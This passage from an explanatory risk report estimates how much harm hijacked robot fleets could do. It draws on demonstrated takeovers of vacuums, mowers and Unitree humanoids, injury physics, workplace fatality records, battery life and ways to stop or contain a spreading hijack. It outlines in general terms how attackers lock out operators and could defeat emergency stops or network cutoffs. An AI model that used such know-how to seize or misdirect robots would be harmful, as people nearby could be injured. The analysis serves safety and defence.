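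A hijacker can lock out a humanoid's operator and direct the robot at a particular person. None of the accounts includes the force of a blow, which would determine whether the target was bruised or killed. The researchers also stood close by and knew where the target was, so the demonstrations don't show that a distant attacker could do the same to a stranger who could run away.

Unitree has received most of the attention partly because its robots are cheap and easy for researchers to buy. Other makers are probably no safer. Qiao reports that DARKNAVY gained control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another Chinese company, in an hour. At the end of 2025 Deep Robotics still had no security department, whereas Unitree had set one up a few months earlier.

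Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Spanish researchers found that an attacker on the robot's local network could steer it and lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix when it published its warning, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Because the attacker must be on the robot's own network, this flaw is a poor way to seize a whole fleet, but it would make a captured robot harder to recover.

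### Failures without an attacker

The best-known cases of many vehicles failing at once involve driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the replies came late and cars waited in the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

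The trouble came from many working cars taking the same sensible precaution at once while relying on the same group of staff. A fleet can therefore fail as a whole without a programming error or a stolen password if all its members need the same scarce help at about the same time.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, froze in Wuhan. They were far fewer than the vacuum cleaners that Azdoufal reached, but they were full-size cars on public roads. An attacker could block streets by causing the same failure.

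Both taxi fleets failed by stopping, as their designers intended the cars to do when in doubt. A hijacker who controls a robot's software need not keep that behaviour. The taxi failures are therefore good evidence of how a shared problem can stop many vehicles at once, but they are little help in predicting what the cars would do if a hijacker wanted them to keep moving.

Single robots going out of control have hurt more people than the known hijacks have. A malfunctioning humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator at a public demonstration in Chengdu, China, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). Xu Zikai of DARKNAVY told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company. He also described a four-legged robot that slammed into children at a robot conference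 in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao gives no cause for either of the accidents Xu described.

These accidents give a rough idea of what happens when a robot malfunctions in a crowd without being aimed at anyone. The robot hits someone nearby, and people then move away or switch it off. Ten thousand such accidents at once could put many people in hospital but kill few. A hijacker who aimed the robots might do more harm, but we have no recorded case from which to estimate how much more.

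### Why the harm has been so small

The researchers had access to far more robots than they used.

| Fleet and researcher | Robots within reach | Robots commanded in tests |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums (Azdoufal) | nearly 7,000 | thousands, by Hollister's account |
| Shark vacuums (tokay0) | up to about 674,000 in one region | 1, from another he owned |
| Yarbo mowers (Makris) | over 11,000 | at least 2, one at a time |
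| Unitree G1 humanoids (Laflamme) | any G1 with the flaw within Bluetooth range | 2, in one room |
| Unitree robots (DARKNAVY) | any online, by Qu's account | 1 or 2 at a time |

The number of injuries was low because the people in control chose to keep it low. Makris left the blades off and backed away. DARKNAVY's robot hit a mannequin. Makris and Finisterre published a restart command when they could have published something much more harmful. The absence of deaths in these tests is therefore almost no evidence of what k would be in a hostile attack.

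The tests are more informative about N and c. They show that one flaw or one set of credentials can give access to thousands of household robots in many countries, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker could capture a large share of the units online. The evidence for humanoids is limited to a few captured robots and DARKNAVY's description of how an attacker could reach the rest.

Most of the robots exposed to hijacking were vacuum cleaners, which are very unlikely to crush anyone. Yarbo's mowers are the most troubling case so far because more than 11,000 of these heavy machines, many with blades, work in gardens where families spend time.

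As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a hostile hijacker moving a whole fleet of robots, or of anyone being injured in such an attack. This is mildly reassuring because the Shark flaw stayed open for about four months after its discovery, and the 2025 Unitree flaw for at least as long, yet apparently nobody used either of them. The most likely reason is that most criminals want money and wouldn't make any by injuring strangers with a robot.

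The absence of attacks also has less comforting possible explanations. A government that had found a way into a foreign robot fleet would have good reason to save it for a crisis, and owners might mistake a quiet hijack for a fault. The record is also too short to rule out much beyond very frequent attacks. Suppose the five fleets of DJI, Shark, Mammotion, Yarbo and Unitree had each been open to attack for a year, which is a guess. If hostile takeovers struck each open fleet once every 20 months on average, the expected number would be three, but there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

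The number of people able to carry out such an attack is probably also growing. Azdoufal, who just wanted to play with his vacuum cleaner, needed only an AI coding assistant. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had found 11 of 21 known past bugs when researchers gave it the software without hints. Makers can use the same tools to find and fix their flaws first, but many are slow to fix them.

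A new public database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, lists 255 published weaknesses specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only about half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. An attacker could exploit about two-thirds of the robot weaknesses over a network without logging in or waiting for the user to do anything. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, but it stresses that these are not proven attacks.

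Recorded Future considers it "almost certain" that a major incident involving robots or other physical AI systems will occur within the next decade. The company sells protection against such incidents. Its definition of a major incident is broad enough to include a long shutdown at a robot-run factory or a legal crisis after a hijacked robot injures one person. The forecast is plausible under that definition, but it could come true without any robot fleet killing a thousand people.

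## How badly can one robot hurt someone?

The number of deaths per exposed robot, k, depends partly on how badly one robot can injure one person. Nobody seems to have measured this for a hijacked robot, so the evidence comes from safety limits, makers' specifications and workplace accidents. The strongest robots have caused deaths for decades, but nearly all are fixed to a factory floor. Most robots that can follow a person are too light or too slow to kill a healthy adult easily. Full-size humanoids are the main uncertain case.

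### How contact causes injury

Whether contact with a robot injures someone depends on force, pressure and energy. Force is how hard the robot pushes, measured in newtons (N). Holding up a 10 kg bag takes about 100 N. Pressure is force divided by area, so a push that is harmless from a flat palm can break the skin if it comes from a sharp corner. Energy matters in a collision because the person's body absorbs some of the moving robot's energy.

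Being trapped by a robot is usually worse than being bumped by one. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explains that clamping squeezes part of the body, such as a hand, while a bump is over almost at once. People can withstand a much higher force in a bump, partly because they can move away from it.

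The best-known limits on contact between robots and people are in the International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066. It covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and its limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people on 29 areas of the body to find how much pressure it took to cause pain, according to Robotiq's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*. They pressed slowly with a small, angular plunger, and *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), says the results also helped to set limits for impacts.

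For most parts of the body, the limit for a steady squeeze is between about 100 and 200 N. A robot that stays within the limits is very unlikely to injure anyone seriously by touch alone. Exceeding them will probably cause pain, but breaking a bone takes far more force, so a robot that exceeds the limits is not necessarily deadly.

The limits also assume that the robot isn't holding anything dangerous. Nelson Shea asked whether a weak, force-limited robot would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife. The force limit does little to make a blade safe, because the edge concentrates a small force on a tiny area.

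A hijacker has no reason to follow a safety standard, so it matters how a robot keeps within the standard's limits. A robot with small motors stays weak whoever controls it, but if only a software setting limits strong motors, a hijacker may be able to change it. Many collaborative arms run their safety functions on a separate controller, which the hijacker would also have to defeat.

### Standards that don't yet fit humanoids

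ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The contact limits are now in its second part, according to Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, a vendor's guide. ISO still lists the 2016 document as published but plans to revise it. Work on a successor with new data on what the human body can withstand began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative safety*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body.

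These documents were written for stationary robot arms. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without actively balancing. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power, the usual way to make a robot safe, can make it fall on someone. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) notes that, for now, businesses that use two-legged robots have to bear the risk of injuries from falls.

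Before ISO began work on this gap, BSI, the British standards body, pointed out that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around, while the standard for service robots leaves out factories. ISO is now preparing a standard for machines that balance actively, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, and a committee is reviewing the draft. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard should therefore appear around 2028. It will cover industrial sites only, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a living room.

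### How strong and fast the machines are

The table gives rounded figures from makers' published specifications. The vacuum row is a typical range for that kind of robot.

| Machine | Weight | Top or typical speed | Load it can lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 3–5 kg | about 0.3 m/s | none |
| Yarbo yard robot | about 90 kg | walking pace or less | none (no arm) |
| Unitree G1, a small humanoid | about 35 kg | 2 m/s | 2–3 kg per arm |
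| Figure 02, a full-size humanoid | about 70 kg | 1.2 m/s | up to 25 kg |
| Universal Robots UR10e, a collaborative arm | about 34 kg | about 1 m/s at the hand | 12.5 kg |
| ABB IRB 6700, a heavy industrial arm | over 1,000 kg | several m/s at the hand | 150–300 kg |

The heavy industrial arm can lift around ten times as much as the full-size humanoid, and the largest industrial arms can lift more than two tonnes. The small humanoid can lift about as much as a toddler can. But lifting capacity is a poor guide to how hard a robot can hit, because a fast-moving arm has momentum even when it carries nothing. Grip force and the force of a robot's hardest blow would be more useful measures here, but makers rarely publish them.

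### What the energy of a collision shows

The energy of a moving object, in joules (J), is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 35 kg humanoid moving at 2 m/s has 70 J of kinetic energy, and a 70 kg humanoid at the same speed has 140 J. A 70 kg adult walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s also has about 70 J. A collision with the smaller robot is therefore roughly like a collision with a walking person, except that the robot is harder.

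Vehicles can carry far more kinetic energy than humanoid robots. A three-tonne driverless forklift moving at 2 m/s carries 6,000 J. An 1,800 kg car at 15 m/s (about 34 miles per hour) carries about 200,000 J, more than 1,400 times as much as the larger humanoid. Most of that difference comes from the car's speed, because doubling a machine's speed quadruples its kinetic energy.

The average force of a collision is the energy the robot loses divided by the distance over which it stops. A robot that loses 140 J over 10 centimetres pushes with 1,400 N, and one that loses it over 2 centimetres pushes with 7,000 N. A person who is free to move absorbs less of the energy. If a 70 kg robot walks into a standing 70 kg person and the two move off together, half the energy goes into their shared movement. If the person has their back to a wall, their body and the robot absorb all of it.

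A humanoid's arms can also do more harm than its walking speed suggests. A hypothetical 4 kg arm moving at 5 m/s would have only 50 J of kinetic energy, but it could deliver most of that through a hard hand to a small part of the victim's body. The kinetic energy of the whole robot is therefore useful for comparing it with a car, but not for estimating the injury from a punch.

The comparison also leaves out injuries that need very little speed. A mower's blades spin under their own power, so they can wound someone even if the mower barely moves. A robot that traps a person against something solid can keep pushing for as long as its motors run. A robot that picks up a heavy or sharp object can do more harm than it could with its hands alone.

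Falls are probably the most important omission for humanoids. If a 70 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 J, roughly four times its kinetic energy when moving at 2 m/s. A bump that wouldn't bruise a healthy adult could also knock over someone frail, who might then break a hip or hit their head. This makes k higher for the same robot in a care home than in a factory.

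### The Figure lawsuit

The most specific public claim about a humanoid's strength comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI, the Californian maker of the Figure 02. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous. The company disputes the suit.

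Gruendel says he ran impact tests on a Figure 02 robot. His complaint, quoted in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*, alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash in the door a quarter of an inch deep.

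Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, reports further allegations that one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, that employees stood near robots without barriers or reliable emergency stops, and that Figure dropped work to certify its emergency stop.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Kalil notes that, by Gruendel's account, he received a raise and a good review a few weeks before he lost his job. That may support his claim about the dismissal, but it isn't evidence of how hard the robot hits.

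The case was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a CNBC article. The tests may be hard to repeat because Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots in September 2026, reportedly to protect details of their design. Its current model, the Figure 03, has a soft exterior, which would spread a blow over a larger area.

The claimed forces are plausible. Skulls generally break at a few thousand newtons, depending on where the blow lands, and trained boxers can punch about that hard. A 70 kg machine with strong motors probably could too. If the two ratios describe the same blow, a skull breaks at about ten times the threshold of pain, so a robot can far exceed the contact limits before it breaks a bone.

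Even if Gruendel is right, his tests would show only what the robot can do when it lands a hard blow squarely. A hijacked robot would also have to find a person, stay upright, reach the head and hit it before the person moved away. Even then, many people survive fractured skulls. The lawsuit is good reason to treat a full-size humanoid as capable of killing someone, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would be fatal.

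### What robots have done at work

The record for factories is much longer. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. The number stayed fairly steady across five-year periods, even though robots became much more common.

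Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths. Machinery caught or crushed 25 of the victims, while only 5 died from being struck. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

The count is uncertain because it depends on how officials described each death. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. Layne's count may be lower because he left out cases that mentioned a robot but turned out to have another cause. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now uses his figure. Both counts amount to only a few deaths a year.

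More recent records suggest a similar rate. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes 20 cases under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine people died, one of them from natural causes. The other eight deaths also average about 1.6 a year, but some descriptions don't make clear that a robot caused the death.

Severe injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Mobile robots probably did less damage to vital parts of the body because most of them are low to the ground.

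Most injuries are much milder than those. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,076 claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Six claims were for permanent total disability and one was for a death. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, many of them from lifting robot parts or loading a machine rather than from being hit by a robot.

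The Ohio claims probably miss some deaths. Layne found six deaths in the state between 1992 and 2017, a period that largely overlaps with the claims study. The state insurer covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers and lets some employers insure themselves. Many of the deaths Layne found were at large companies, which are the most likely to insure themselves. The rate of one death in 1,076 claims is therefore too low to use as an estimate of how deadly robots are.

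The number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be part of the reason. But safeguards against accidents may not work against someone who wants to cause harm. In nearly all these cases the robot was doing its normal job and workers were trying to stay out of its way, so the records show which machines can kill but can't be used to work out k for a hijack.

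There is no comparable record for humanoids. The accidents already described, including the one that injured a spectator in Chengdu, are too few and too poorly documented to give a rate. A census of workplace deaths would also miss most harm to customers, spectators and families, whom humanoids will increasingly meet.

### Why the strongest arms reach so few people

A heavy industrial arm could kill almost anyone it hit or trapped, but it can usually reach no more than a few metres from its base. The traditional robots in Layne's study mostly worked in cages or cells that kept people away.

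Most industrial robots can't detect what is around them, as Murashov and colleagues observe, so they will move through a space even if someone is standing there. This is why employers need the fences. It also limits a hijacker, because an arm without cameras can't aim at a person.

Fences don't protect people who go inside them. *Occupational Fatality* (1985) describes an early US death in which a worker entered a robot's work area and was trapped between the back of the moving robot and a fixed pole. The investigators noted that the barrier was probably better at stopping people who wandered in than people who went in on purpose.

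The standard protection for maintenance workers is to switch off the power and lock the switch, so that nobody can restart the machine while they are inside. This should also protect them from a hijacker, because no software command can move a motor that has no power. Workers who skip the lock to save time would be at risk, and many of the deaths in the accident records happened after workers did this.

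Cages are also less common than they used to be. In the Ohio claims where Suresh and colleagues could tell whether the robot had a cage, 69% of the robots had none. Many of those were probably collaborative arms, which are far weaker than a car factory's welding robots. A collaborative arm could injure the people who work beside it, but everyone else could get out of reach by taking a few steps back.

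### Which machines could kill the people they reach

The table combines the accident records with the specifications, and its judgments are rough.

| Machine | Could it kill an adult? | Whom could it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy industrial arm | Yes, and such arms have | Workers inside its cell |
| Driverless forklift | Yes, and such machines have | Workers across a warehouse or factory |
| Collaborative arm | Unlikely, unless it holds something dangerous | Workers next to it |
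| Large yard robot | Plausibly, by crushing or with blades | Families and neighbours outdoors |
| Full-size humanoid | Plausibly, with a hard blow or a fall | Staff and, increasingly, the public |
| Small humanoid | Unlikely, except through a bad fall | Staff, the public and some households |
| Robot vacuum | Almost never | Nearly everyone in the home |

Driverless forklifts get less attention than humanoids, but there is stronger evidence that they can seriously hurt people. Forklifts were involved in 4 of the 41 deaths Layne counted. In one case, a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Driverless forklifts are heavy and can travel, but they stay on industrial sites, where most of the people nearby have had some training and know how to stop them.

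Large yard robots are probably the most dangerous machines in home use. But the reporter in the Yarbo test was already lying down, and most adults could walk away. Small children and people who can't move quickly would be in more danger.

Full-size humanoids have hands and could go almost anywhere people go, but there are still few of them. Accounts of the GEEKCon demonstration don't give the force of the robot's blow. Until makers or independent laboratories publish impact tests, the best guess is that a full-size humanoid could kill a person with a well-placed blow, but most of its blows would not be fatal.

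## How long could a hijacked fleet keep going?

The number of deaths per exposed robot, k, depends on how long the robot keeps running as well as how strong it is. A robot that stops after two minutes can reach far fewer people than one that keeps moving all day. The harm window ends when the robot's battery runs out, it breaks down, it loses a network link it needs, or somebody stops it, whichever happens first.

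W = min(battery, breakdown, link, response)

The robots in a hijacked fleet would probably stop at different times over several hours, because some could keep running longer than others. An attacker might secretly control the fleet for months before using it, so the times below start at the first harmful movement.

### How long one charge lasts

A robot's run time is the energy in its battery divided by the average power it uses. A 2 kWh battery in a robot that uses 500 W (0.5 kW) lasts 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 hours. If the robot used twice as much power, the battery would last two hours. Boston Dynamics (2025) rates its Atlas humanoid at four hours in ordinary use and two hours with heavy lifting.

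The other figures in the table also come from manufacturers, including Figure AI (*F.03 Battery Development*), Unitree, 1X (*NEO*) and Boston Dynamics (*Spot Specifications*). The last column is battery capacity divided by run time.

| Robot | Battery | Rated run time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, humanoid | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 W |
| Unitree H2 Plus, humanoid | 0.97 kWh | about 3 hours | 320 W |
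| 1X NEO, home humanoid | 0.84 kWh | 4 hours | 210 W |
| Spot, four-legged robot | 0.56 kWh | about 1.5 hours | 380 W |

A few new models should last longer. UBTECH's Walker S3, unveiled in November 2026, can work for eight hours on a charge, according to the Chinese news report *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (凤凰网, 2026). But in July UBTECH said that full-size humanoids typically run for only two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). The company was responding to criticism of another model's battery, so it had a reason to make short run times sound normal, though its estimate matches most of the run times in the table.

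Most robots would have less than a full charge when an attack began. If charge levels were spread evenly from empty to full, the average robot would have half its run time left, or one to two hours for a typical full-size humanoid. Standing still would not add much time. Spot, for example, lasts three hours with its motors off, twice as long as in normal use, so it couldn't wait for days away from a charger.

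Robot vacuums typically run for an hour or more and then drive back to a dock to recharge, so they could keep going much longer than one charge lasts. A growing number of humanoids can recharge themselves too.

### Robots that recharge themselves

UBTECH describes the Walker S2 as the first humanoid able to change its own battery. It carries two batteries, can run on either, and swaps one at a special station in less than three minutes. Atlas can also change its own battery in about three minutes. Galbot's S1 can change its own battery too and runs for up to eight hours, according to *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026). *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (Ubergizmo, 2026) describes a Samsung humanoid with the same ability.

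These robots still need a working station, a charged spare battery and a clear path to the station. Atlas's battery lasts four hours and takes 1.5 hours to charge, so ten robots working around the clock need about four batteries charging at any time. If staff cut the power to the chargers when all ten robots and all four spares were full, the 14 batteries would keep the robots running for 5.6 hours each. Without the power cut, they could continue until they broke down or someone stopped them.

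Home robots need less equipment to recharge. Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* describes a humanoid that steps onto a wireless stand and charges through its feet. 1X says its NEO robot plugs itself in and needs six minutes of charging for each hour of running. If it could keep up that rate, it could move for 60 minutes out of every 66 until somebody unplugged the charger or switched off the circuit.

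Robots in a large fleet can also block each other when they go to recharge. *Frequent dwell charging cuts robot battery weight* (O'Shei, 2026) relays a warning from the head of WiBotic, a wireless charger company, that sending robots across a building to recharge when they run low works for five robots but causes gridlock with forty. WiBotic sells an alternative, so it has a financial interest in this claim, but a hijacked fleet could easily make the queues worse if every robot went to charge at about the same time.

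BBC Science Focus' *How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?* argues that people could probably defeat a robot army by controlling its access to recharging. This is broadly right for today's robots, because every charger is in a building where someone can cut the power. But it gives no protection during the first few hours, and it depends on thousands of owners each cutting the power to their chargers. A power company could cut off a whole district instead, but that would leave homes and hospitals without electricity.

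### From a record run to a day's work

In 2026 a humanoid ran the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, averaging about 7 m/s (25 km/h). That was almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, and the best robot time in 2025 had been over two and a half hours. But *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that the robot ran a pre-mapped track in its own lane, and that a support crew followed in case something broke.

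IDC reports that more than 100 teams entered and 38% used fully autonomous navigation, including the winner. It also credits liquid cooling and batteries that teams could swap without shutting the robot down. The race shows that a specially prepared humanoid can outrun almost anyone for most of an hour. But a hijacked shop robot would have no mapped lane or crew, and most commercial models are much slower, so the race is weak evidence of how long one could operate unsupported.

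Better evidence comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where Figure 02 humanoids loaded metal parts. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time over an 11-month deployment, in ten-hour weekday shifts. That is about 125 shifts, or six months' work for one robot. Fortune (2025) found that BMW was using a single Figure robot for one limited task that spring, although Figure's chief executive had spoken of a "fleet".

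Figure reported few hardware failures. The forearm failed most often, which heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* attributes to heat in a tightly packed space. Figure aimed for the robot to work a full shift without anyone having to correct or maintain it. According to Assembly Magazine, the company did not say how well the robots met its targets.

These data are too thin to give an average time between failures, but a simple formula shows why it matters. If breakdowns happen at random, the share of robots still working after t hours is

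share still working = e^(−t/M)

where M is the average time between failures in hours. If M were 100 hours, a hypothetical value much worse than the BMW trial suggests, 96% of the robots would still be working after four hours and 79% after a day. After a week without repairs, about 19% would be. Breakdowns would therefore do little to shorten an attack that lasted one battery charge, but they would gradually wear down a fleet that could recharge.

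### Heat, falls and wear

A hijacker would probably work the robots much harder than a car factory does. Robots overheated and were damaged during data collection for *ASAP*, a project that trained a humanoid to make fast, athletic movements, according to *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on designing humanoids for human surroundings, recommends planning work around the time that motors and electronics need to cool.

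Heat limits a robot less at moderate effort. In tests described in *RAIPAL* (2026), engineers ran each joint of a new humanoid arm at its predicted continuous limit and measured its temperature. Their model suggests that the arm can hold most loads for longer than a person can. A hijacked robot could therefore keep pushing or holding something for hours, but it might have to stop and cool after a burst of running or hitting.

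NEO's specifications give a rough idea of how quickly a robot might wear out. Its joints are moved by tendons, cords that pull on the limbs much as muscles do. 1X rates the tendons for two million cycles at ordinary load, but only 100,000 at three times that load. At one cycle a second, they would reach those limits after about 23 days of continuous movement at ordinary load, or 28 hours at the higher load. The battery would run out many times before then, so wear matters only if the robot can keep recharging.

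Falls could end the attack sooner. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis on research humanoids, reports reliable door-opening but no repeated tests of walking through the doorway, because the walking was unreliable and testing it could have damaged the robot beyond repair. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), also on research humanoids, calls unreliable hardware a persistent bottleneck and stresses the need for spare parts.

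Commercial robots are probably sturdier than these prototypes, and manufacturers are making them easier to repair. UBTECH says repairs to the Walker S3 take 76% less time, partly because its arms come off quickly, but a person still has to fit the new arm. NEO needs routine maintenance too, which 1X's service team can do in customers' homes, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. A hijacked fleet would lose this help, so it might last for days but probably not for months, unless an AI could maintain its own machines.

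### What happens when the link drops

Turning off the network may not stop a hijacked robot, because many robots can move without one. Balance control, in particular, has to run on board. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of research on the security of remotely operated robots, reports that a four-legged robot adjusts its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. If an operator is steering one up a flight of stairs, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step and fall.

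Robots vary more in where they do their planning. The table includes Waymo's driverless taxis for comparison.

| Robot | What it uses a link for | Could it keep going without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H2 Plus | Updates and remote shutdown | Probably, since its AI models and controls run on board |
| Atlas | Work orders, or remote control by headset or tablet | Probably, in its autonomous mode |
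| 1X NEO | A remote expert for chores it hasn't learned | Probably, for chores it knows |
| Waymo taxi | Confirmation from staff in some confusing situations | Only partly, since some cars wait for a reply |

The specifications for the three robots don't cover what happens when the link drops, so the last column is partly a guess. NEO seems to have relied most on remote help. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported in February that NEO still needed help with chores, and eWeek says early models depend on remote human oversight.

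Engineers can build a robot that stops when it loses contact. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 set up at a small work station for Siemens, the industrial technology company. A safety controller kept in regular wireless contact with the robot. If that contact broke off for too long, a timer would make the robot stop and stand still, keeping its balance.

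However, a hijacker might be able to remove this behaviour. Cutting the link would stop someone steering the robot remotely, but it might not stop harmful software or instructions already on the robot. It would also prevent the maker from sending a stop command or repaired software.

Owners might also find it hard to disconnect a robot completely. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a 5G mobile connection, so turning off the home router would not isolate it. Sabouri notes that some Unitree robots stayed constantly connected to the maker's servers, possibly without their operators' knowledge.

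### How people could stop the robots

A walking humanoid can fall when it loses power. The usual methods for certifying a safe stop don't fit it because they are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

Their work station had a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, and an emergency stop button. Either one made the controller send a stop command, and the robot could not start again until an operator reset the system. The researchers could use existing standards to assess everything until the command left the controller. They could not certify the last step because it depended on the robot's own balancing software, which ran on a computer with no safety rating.

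An emergency stop button that relies on the robot's software is useless if an attacker has changed that software to ignore it. Yarbo's emergency stop may have had a related weakness, since Makris said a hacker could release it remotely. Boston Dynamics says Atlas pauses when a person comes within a certain distance, but in a hijack that protection would work only if it didn't depend on anything the hijacker could change. Barez argues for a physical emergency brake that works even if the robot's AI fails.

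Cutting the power directly is more reliable, but the robot will probably fall. Sabouri cites research in which robots that collapsed hit the ground about three times as fast as those that lowered themselves under control, and therefore with about nine times the energy. A power switch is still worth having, because a robot that falls once is usually less dangerous than one that keeps attacking. The H2 Plus has a quick-release battery, but it would be hard to remove while the robot was swinging its arms.

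People can also get out of danger without stopping the robot, by leaving or by shutting a door behind them. The door research suggests that many humanoids still have trouble getting through doorways, and a locked door should work better than one that is only closed. People may therefore be in danger for much less time than the robot keeps moving.

| Where the robot is | What would probably end the danger first | Rough time in danger |
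|---|---|---|
| Industrial site with trained staff | Staff cut the power or leave the area | Seconds to minutes |
| Shop or public building | People move away, then staff isolate the robot | Minutes |
| Home with healthy adults | They leave or shut a door | Minutes |
| Home or care room with someone who can't leave | Help arrives or the battery runs out | Minutes to hours |

These times are judgments, since nobody has timed how people respond to a real hijack. They also assume that people understand the danger, but the first few victims would probably think their robot had a fault and might go up to it to see what was wrong.

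The maker could respond across many robots at once by blocking stolen accounts, changing passwords or shutting down its servers. Once it knew about an attack that depended on those servers, it could end the attack within minutes. Recognising the attack might take much longer, especially if the maker at first denied the problem, as Yarbo did.

### Outrunning an infection

If a hijack spreads from robot to robot, stopping the first machine quickly could protect many others. Sabouri models this in the same way as an epidemic. Each robot is a point on a contact network, with a line between any two that are close enough to communicate. An infected robot tries to infect its neighbours at a rate β, the number of successful attempts per second. Over a short time Δt, the chance that a healthy robot becomes infected is

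P = 1 − (1 − β × Δt)^n

where n is the number of infected robots within range. If β is 0.1 and a robot has three infected neighbours, its chance of infection in one second is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Sabouri's own version adds up the neighbours one by one but gives the same answer.

Containing the infection requires detecting it before it spreads. Sabouri estimates that an infection using the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots would spread at a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per second, so detection would have to take less than about two to ten seconds. No human could do this reliably, so the fleet would need automatic detection. Sabouri's rates are very uncertain because the published demonstrations involved only one or two robots, and nobody has measured an outbreak.

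Sabouri proposes several targets for future systems:

- Detection should catch at least 90% of coordinated attacks across the fleet.
- The system should isolate an infected robot within ten seconds of detecting it, cutting the spread rate by more than 90%.
- No more than one other robot should become infected within 30 seconds of the first.

These are proposals, and no robot fleet is known to meet them. They are also not very consistent with each other. At the slower rate of 0.1, detection could take up to ten seconds and isolation another ten. By then a neighbour within range would have about an 86% chance of infection, so a robot with several neighbours would probably have infected more than one. To prevent this, isolation would have to take much less than ten seconds, or the robots would have to stand further apart.

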